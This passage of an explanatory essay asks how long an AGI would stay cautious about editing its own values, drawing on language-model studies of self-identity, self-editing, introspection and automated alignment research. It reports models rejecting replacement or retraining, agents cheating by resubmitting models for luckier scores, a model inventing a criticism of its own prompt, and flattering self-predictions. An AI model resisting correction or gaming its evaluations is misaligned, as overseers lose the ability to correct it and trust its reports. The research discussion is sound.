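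The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to replace or end one of these things while keeping everything else the same. Models that identified with their parameters rejected replacement of their parameters 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. The corresponding rise was 24 points for models that identified with their preferences and only 8 for those that identified with their goal. Training did not make the models more defensive in general. Those that identified with their model family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else.

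If a brain-like AGI's attitude to self-editing depended on its idea of itself in this way, it might be cautious about the wrong edits. An AGI that identified with its parameters might refuse a harmless edit to them. One that identified with its memories might delete its sympathy drive without alarm, as long as it still remembered Ana. The second AGI should eventually reject that edit to preserve its goals, because it would want Ana to do well whatever it took itself to be. But it would first have to notice that the edit threatened that wish.

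The models that identified with their parameters also became more willing to be shut down and deleted if an identical copy would carry on their work. They approved this in 74 per cent of decisions, compared with 47 per cent for the untrained models. If the replacement was an unrelated model, they approved in only 18 per cent. An AGI that thought of its backup as itself might similarly take risks with its running version that it would otherwise refuse.

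All these choices were hypothetical, so a wrong answer had no consequences for the models. The maintainer's proposals also specified what would change and what would stay the same.

### What language models do when they can edit themselves

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being retrained. This shows that a system may resist changes people want to make to it, but an AGI could do so and still be careless when editing itself.

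In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models from 2024 and 2025 write and rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. In each round it could draft a new one, try it out in conversations and adopt it, or declare that it had finished. Each model went through the whole process three times with no assigned goal, three times with the task of making itself happier, and three times with the task of making itself better.

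Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to stop in all 18 of their runs, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let one of the other GPT-4o runs continue to the 101st version, and the model still did not stop. Opus discarded 72 per cent of the prompts it drafted, compared with less than 4 per cent for GPT-4o. Opus also ran about 14 trial conversations a round, while GPT-4o ran three.

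Opus behaved as a cautious AGI might, but opacity does not seem to have been the reason. It typically explained that it had tested the prompt and found no evidence that a further change would help, which means it expected g to be close to zero. The models could read every word of what they were editing, and their parameters stayed the same, so Stroganov's experiment has no equivalent of premise 2.

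Stroganov's study is more informative about whether an agent checks its own changes. In the runs where the task was to become better, Stroganov counted how often a model repeated an earlier test question after a later edit, which could show whether an earlier gain had survived. Grok-4, from xAI, did this 37 times. GPT-4o did it once in 531 conversations. Opus never did, though it stopped so early that it had few opportunities. The count includes only exact repeats, so the true figures may be higher. An AGI that edited itself as GPT-4o did could easily miss a gradual loss of its concern for Ana.

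The task also made a difference. The models chose to stop in 15 of 18 runs when they had no assigned goal, but in only seven when told to improve themselves. Grok-4 chose to stop in none of its three improvement runs, which ended when it hit a technical limit, but in all six of its other runs. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs of each kind, but they suggest that an agent can become less willing to leave itself alone when it takes improvement to be its job. A brain-like AGI whose reward code strongly favoured competence could be under similar pressure all the time.

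A more basic obstacle to seeing a risk is that a system can be wrong about itself. In one conversation, an edited version of Opus criticised its own prompt for using the word "sycophancy" several times. A separate version that was testing it pointed out that the word did not appear in the prompt, and the edited version admitted that it had made the criticism up. It was wrong about a short text in front of it, so an AGI could be at least as wrong about values that it cannot read.

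Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the models' prompts, even after a hundred rewrites. This is mildly encouraging for an AGI that hopes its values would survive repeated edits. But Stroganov measured only the prompts' wording, not whether the models' behavior became more or less honest. The parameters, which gave each model its original habits, also stayed the same.

Behavior generally varied more between models than between tasks. The models all had the same tools and the same opportunity to stop, so what they did probably depended mostly on how their developers had trained them. If this holds for brain-like AGIs, two of them could accept the same argument for caution, but only one might act on it.

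### Models that help to build their successors

Language models now do much of the work of making new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. If Claude had goals it wanted to keep and thought its successor might not share them, we would expect from premise 5 that it would be somewhat reluctant to help build it.

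Claude's work on new models is weak evidence that it has no reluctance to help build them. The company decides whether to build a new model and what it should be like, and Claude works on the resulting tasks. A model fixing a fault in a training program may not represent its task as replacing itself, just as an engineer repairing a conveyor belt may not think about what the factory makes. Even if it did, refusing one task would probably not stop the new model from being built, since someone else could do the work. Salib sets such cases aside, since his argument concerns AIs that pursue goals of their own. He warns separately that people might use AI systems with no awareness of their situation to improve AI.

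A refusal would also be hard to interpret. A model might decline to change a successor's values because its developers had trained it to avoid sensitive topics, or because the request resembled misuse. Cooperation would not imply that a model was indifferent to its own values either, because a model with some attachment to them might help in order to gain influence over the successor. When Hao and Ho gave their retrained models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

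A better test of premise 5 would have an agent decide whether to make a real change to itself and record its reasoning before it acted. Researchers could offer it two edits with the same expected benefit, one with well-documented effects and one untried, and make it give something up if it declined both. They would first ask how likely it thought each edit was to damage what it cared about, and how much risk it would accept. If it sincerely put the risk of the untried edit at 5 per cent and its own limit at 1 per cent, but chose that edit anyway, it would clearly have seen the reason for caution and not acted on it.

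## How long the caution would last as self-understanding grows

An AGI might learn to read its own values, so if their opacity deters it from self-editing, it may do so only for a time. The period of caution starts when the AGI can edit itself and sees the risk. It ends when the AGI can verify edits well enough to make them. If t stands for the time at which each ability appears, the period lasts for:

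max(0, t(verify) − max(t(edit), t(see risk)))

Suppose the AGI sees the risk in year 1, gains access to its own files in year 3 and learns to verify edits in year 8. Its caution then lasts five years, from year 3 to year 8. If it had learned to verify edits in year 2, before it had access, it would have had no cautious period.

How well an AGI must understand itself before making an edit depends on the edit. If it would accept a 50 per cent risk of losing its enjoyment of compliments, it could make an edit with that risk years before an edit that endangered its concern for Ana.

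### Which ability comes first

Salib bases his prediction on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. There are six possible orders. The first three columns of this table follow his account, and the last applies the definition above.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people | Period of caution |
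|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops to work on alignment | Moderate | From seeing the risk to solving alignment |
| 2. Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without stopping | High | None |
| 3. See risk, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low | From being able to improve to solving alignment |
| 4. See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | None |
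| 5. Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | None |
| 6. Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | None |

Only the first and third orders include a period of caution, because alignment comes last only in those two. In the fourth, the AI waits because it can't yet improve itself, not because it is cautious.

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, since easier problems usually get solved before harder ones. Recognising the risk comes first because it takes only part of the knowledge needed for deliberate self-improvement. He ranks alignment as the hardest because aligned AIs are apparently a rare kind of capable AI, so anyone trying to build one would probably discover many ways of building capable, unaligned AIs first. Humans fit this ranking, since most can understand the danger, a few can improve AI, and nobody has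 solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, if the AIs can influence it. A less capable AI would wait longer, because it would have to solve alignment with the abilities it already had. People would face a similarly hard problem and might solve it first, though they could lose that chance by building superhuman AI themselves.

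No such plateau has appeared among language models, some of which can now do machine-learning research. But companies decide whether to build the next model, so this hardly tests the prediction. The prediction also fits a brain-like AGI poorly, because such an AGI would keep learning without editing itself. It could study its own alignment for years and become much better at the subject without changing its reward code.

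Salib finds some comfort even in scenarios where AI solves alignment early. He argues that if those scenarios were likely, alignment would have to be easier than he thinks, so people would probably solve it soon too. This follows only if people and the AI face the same problem. If an AGI can easily keep its own values but people struggle to give it human ones, it could stop being cautious about editing itself while people still had no idea how to align it.

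### Keeping values without stating them

To align an AI, people have to work out what they want, express it in a form the AI can learn from, and check that the AI has learned it. An AGI editing itself can skip the first two steps. It only has to check that its edited self cares about the same things, whatever they are, much as a clerk can check a photocopy of a contract in a language they can't read.

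The AGI also already has the right values by its own standard. Salib's point that aligned AIs are rare applies mainly to building a new one. Small changes to an existing mind may often leave its values mostly intact. In the steering experiments described earlier, at least half of the pairs of behaviours showed no side effect.

But photocopying is easier than editing, because every difference between a copy and the original is a mistake, whereas an AGI that deletes its wish for approval wants some differences. If the edited copy stops asking Ana whether she liked its work, that could be the intended result or the first sign that it no longer cares what happens to her. The AGI can't tell which without knowing something about why it used to ask. Its concepts will also continue to change, so keeping its values won't always mean keeping the same numbers.

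Self-alignment is therefore probably easier than aligning an AGI with people, at least for small edits. How much easier depends on what the AGI can find out about itself. It could introspect, read its own parameters, run copies of itself and work faster than any human team. Most of the evidence on these advantages comes from language models.

### What introspection reveals

People are not very reliable judges of their own minds. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. According to the survey, the evidence that language models have privileged access to their own states is mixed. One fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information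 the records didn't contain. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers tracked its own internal probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

In some experiments, researchers plant a thought in a model by adding a concept's pattern of activity to the model's internal activity. They then ask whether the model notices, and can check its answer because they know what they planted. In the version that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints in full, they tell the model that half of the trials will contain no planted thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect and name the planted concept, but warns that the rest of the model's account of the experience may have been invented.

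*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear internal signs that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected concepts planted in it, although it normally answered that nothing had happened. The signs grew weaker in the model's last layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms hardly increased. An AGI's answer about whether an edit had changed it might therefore depend on whether it believed it could tell.

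Noticing a planted word is very different from knowing one's values. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested something closer to the latter by training models to have hidden preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as noise and price. The training examples showed only which product each character would choose. The researchers then asked the models to state the weights, which they had not been trained to do.

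The largest model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights (1 would be perfect), but its descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An edited copy of the AGI could likewise act on a new value while sincerely describing the old one, and a longer trial might bring the description up to date. Two of the smaller models chose well, but their descriptions tended to be the opposite of how they chose.

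These preferences were narrow and simple enough to fit in five numbers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested ordinary behaviour in 12 models, using nine evaluations of traits such as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations, and the predictions were compared with what it did. The average correlation was only 0.04. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer because a user objected, whatever the subject.

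Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when the models answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The models' answers seemed to reflect how AI assistants usually behave, with little extra information about the particular model. Their answers were more flattering when they were about themselves, with estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent. The most capable models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

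This is a problem for an AGI that hopes to understand itself by becoming more intelligent, and a worse one for the first AGI of its kind, which would have no similar systems to generalise from. An AGI might learn more about itself from records than from introspection. Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's measured history to another language model, which predicted the first model's behaviour better than the first model did with the same history. An AGI could give its own records to an unedited copy of itself and ask the copy to judge them as if they belonged to another system.

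### Reading its own parameters

An AGI with access to its own files could measure its internal activity directly instead of relying on what it could report. The researchers did this with the Qwen model whose answers denied what it had detected.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives an idea of how much a model's reports about itself leave out. The researchers measured how each pattern of internal activity changes the model's chance of later saying a particular word, averaged over many texts. This picks out the patterns the model is ready to put into words, which never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in its activity.

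To test whether the rest could also affect the model's reports, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced its internal pattern for that item with the pattern for another. When they replaced only the part that was ready to be put into words, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced only the remainder, which makes up about 93 per cent of a typical concept's pattern, this happened in 5 per cent of trials.

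According to Anthropic's summary, this reportable part is not involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. The models used it when they had to carry an idea from one step of reasoning to the next, but well-practised processing could go on without it. If a brain-like AGI were similar, its oldest values might be the hardest to find this way. After years of helping Ana, it might help her without any concept of her welfare passing through the part of its activity that it could describe.

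The technique takes little compute, and it has exposed content that did not appear in models' output. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it found words such as "secretly" and "trick". But it produces a list of single words without showing how they relate. For the AGI, the list might contain "Ana", "pleased" and "me", which wouldn't show whether the AGI wanted Ana to be pleased or wanted to be the one who pleased her. The researchers decline to claim that monitoring this activity would be enough to catch a misaligned plan.

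Atkinson and colleagues found a way to judge a model's self-report without understanding it. They measured which parts of the model mattered when it made a choice and which mattered when it described its preferences. In 32 models whose descriptions were accurate, the similarity between the two sets averaged 0.34, where 1 would mean identical, compared with 0.08 in 32 matched models whose descriptions were inaccurate. An AGI could use a test like this to decide how far to trust what it seemed to know about itself. So far, the method has worked only on preferences that the researchers had put into the models.

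### Copies and speed

AI systems can already do some alignment work faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the score. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

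The agents overtook the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

In another trial, the agents used Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

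The agents changed the training, tested the result and kept what worked, without anyone having to decode a model's parameters. An AGI could do the same with copies of itself. The experiment also weakens Salib's ranking, since the same systems acquired some skill at both machine-learning research and alignment at about the same time. If both skills grow together, alignment may come last, but only by a short time.

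The agents had ready-made tests, though, and Chen and colleagues point out that they would have nothing to work towards if a fault was new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. An AGI would have to write its own tests of whether it still cared about Ana. It could record thousands of its present choices and use those, since it would be trying to keep its values and wouldn't need to state them. But the tests would have to be varied, because when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

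Chen and colleagues also expect "recursive self-alignment" to slow down naturally. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only after days of work, so each test for them takes days. Capability may improve faster because feedback on it is easier to get. An AGI's ability to edit itself would then grow faster than its ability to verify the edits.

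### Why self-knowledge stays incomplete

However good its tools, an AGI can't hold a complete working model of itself in its mind and have room left for anything else. If it gave 1 per cent of its capacity to understanding itself, its self-model would have to leave out or compress almost everything. It could keep a full copy of itself on another machine without understanding how that copy works. Running the copy would show what the AGI would do only in the situations it tested.

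This limit is less serious than it sounds, because an AGI needs to predict only what an edit would do to the values it cares about, just as a forecaster can predict tomorrow's rain without tracking every molecule of air. The hard part is knowing which details it can safely ignore. In the invented example of the AGI that deleted its enjoyment of a rival's setbacks, the edit's effect depended on whether the AGI had learned one score for watching people or two.

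Learning also makes self-understanding harder, because it changes what the AGI is trying to understand. Suppose the AGI needs six months to interpret the part of its world model that concerns Ana, and ordinary learning alters 1 per cent of the entries each week. By the time it finishes, about 23 per cent of them will have changed. It could study a paused copy instead, but its findings would then describe the AGI as it was six months earlier.

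Studying itself could also change the AGI. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. A brain-like AGI learns from everything it thinks about. If it discovered that it helped Ana mainly for the praise, it might feel proud, ashamed or indifferent, and that reaction would slightly change the value it had just identified.

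### Predicting a smarter self

Even if the AGI could read every one of its parameters, it could not predict exactly what a more intelligent version of itself would do, so it would have to trust that version without knowing how it would act. Someone who could predict a chess program's every move would play as well as the program does, but a weaker player can still predict that the program will probably win. Theorists call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that an author could not convincingly portray a mind far beyond their own.

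Much of the theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, where researchers asked what would happen if an agent insisted on proof. Imagine a successor that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve this successor, the original has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, makes that surprisingly hard if both reason from the same assumptions. Writing □φ for "these assumptions prove φ", the theorem is:

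if the assumptions prove (□φ → φ), then they prove φ

If an agent could prove from its assumptions the statement "if these assumptions prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, so its assumptions would be inconsistent and useless. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are always right, and so cannot prove this of a successor with the same assumptions. It could approve a successor with weaker assumptions, but that successor would face the same limit, so each generation could prove less than the last.

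Theorists have found partial ways around this, for example by letting agents reason with probabilities. A brain-like AGI would act on learned scores and wouldn't demand proof. It would come to trust an edited copy of itself as people come to trust a new colleague, by watching it do well. But its own intelligence limits what it can check. It could see that a smarter copy handled Ana's taxes properly, but it might not understand the copy's plan for her pension well enough to tell whether the plan served her.

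The Sonnet experiment shows that a system with tests available can improve one slightly more capable than itself, which suggests that an AGI could increase its intelligence in small steps. Deleting envy hardly raises the problem of working on a more capable system, because the edited AGI would be about as clever as before. We should therefore expect caution about increases in intelligence to outlast caution about most edits to drives.

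### From five weeks to never

Nobody can say how long the caution would last, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that at first, 20 per cent of the edits the AGI judges to be safe would in fact corrupt its values, and that progress in understanding itself repeatedly halves this error rate. After n halvings it is:

20% × (½)ⁿ

Five halvings take the rate to 10 per cent, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, which is below the 1 per cent limit from the earlier example. The AGI would be cautious for five years if the rate halved every year, and for five weeks if it halved every week.

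How long the caution lasts depends more on the time each halving takes than on the limit. The stricter limit of one in ten thousand, from the example of a hundred edits, would require 11 halvings, only about twice as many as the looser limit. If each halving took a year instead of a week, the caution would last 52 times as long.

Some agents can outdo experienced researchers in an afternoon, which suggests the caution might last only weeks. But it could last much longer if the AGI has to watch each edited copy for six months to see whether its sympathy fades, because thinking faster wouldn't shorten the wait much. Running trials on many copies at once would help. As with the test situations earlier, the AGI would need about 300 trials without a failure to be confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At six months each, these would take 150 years one after another, but 300 copies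 could finish them in six months.

Progress might also get harder. If the first halving took a week and each one after that took twice as long as the last, five would take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 weeks. And some errors might never go away. Suppose 2 per cent of apparently safe edits would go wrong only because of discoveries that nobody has made yet. The error rate would then be:

2% + 18% × (½)ⁿ

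The figure is about 2.6 per cent after five halvings and never falls below 2 per cent. The caution would therefore be permanent for an edit with a limit of 1 per cent, however well the AGI came to understand its present self. It would end after three halvings for an edit with a limit of 5 per cent.

### When confidence outruns accuracy

The discussion so far assumes that the AGI knows its error rate. It might instead overestimate how well it understands itself and stop being cautious too early. Suppose its true error rate halves every year but its estimate halves every six months. After two and a half years, it believes the rate is 0.6 per cent when it is about 3.5 per cent. With the gains and losses from the earlier example, it would go ahead with an edit worth about −2.5 on average.

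An AGI that knew nothing about its values might therefore be safer from its own mistakes than one that knew a little, because it would have no reason to believe that an edit was harmless. A partial theory of itself would let it explain why an edit should work, but the explanation would omit whatever the theory had left out. The participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were confident but wrong, and the models that described their preferences backwards gave no sign of the error. The self-ratings of the retrained models described earlier were also overconfident, since they recovered more than the models' behaviour did.

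Wanting an edit could make this worse. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. An AGI eager to remove its envy might similarly repeat a test that its edited copy had failed. If a test misses 5 per cent of corruptions and its errors are independent, a corrupt copy that takes it five times has about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once.

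The AGI could protect itself with the precautions that the researchers used on their agents. Each agent had to write up its method before it saw any results, and a separate monitor checked the code against the description. An AGI could write down what it expected an edit to do, have an unedited copy run the trial, and record how often its predictions were right. This would correct its confidence about effects that appear within the trial, but would do little to correct its confidence about effects that take ten years to appear, because it would have no ten-year results to compare with its predictions.

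### Becoming easier to read

An AGI might replace its mind with one that is easier to understand instead of learning to understand the one it has. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, notes that today's AIs understand their own parameters no better than people understand their neurons. It predicts that this will eventually change, perhaps because an AI learns to edit its parameters or figures out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

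The AGI would have to move its values into a new design while they were still opaque, and this would be a far larger edit than deleting a drive. But it would have to take that risk only once. Suppose the move has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting its values and, if it succeeds, makes a hundred later edits completely safe, each worth 1. The AGI then gains 100 if the move succeeds and loses 99 if it fails, so the move is worth making at any risk below about 50 per cent. Without it, the AGI's values would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving all hundred edits, at the 1 per cent risk per edit assumed earlier. The opacity that makes the AGI wary of small edits could therefore give it a good reason to make the move.

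The AGI's learned values could also become more readable gradually. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters that chose well but couldn't describe its preferences. When they allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers to change during training, its descriptions became much more accurate. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in early enough layers for its existing language abilities to use it. Restricting the layers could slow training, so more readable values may take longer to learn.

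Another method is to train a model to say what it values. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model trained to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal activity. Removing those patterns undid much of the improvement. An AGI could train itself to explain why it was helping Ana whenever it helped her, and its concern for her might then become easier to find.

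But the training changed the model's behaviour as well as making its reasons more visible. An AGI that practised explaining its concern for Ana might come to care about whatever the explanation described. If the explanation was slightly wrong, the AGI would be able to read its new values, but they would no longer be quite the ones it had wanted to keep.
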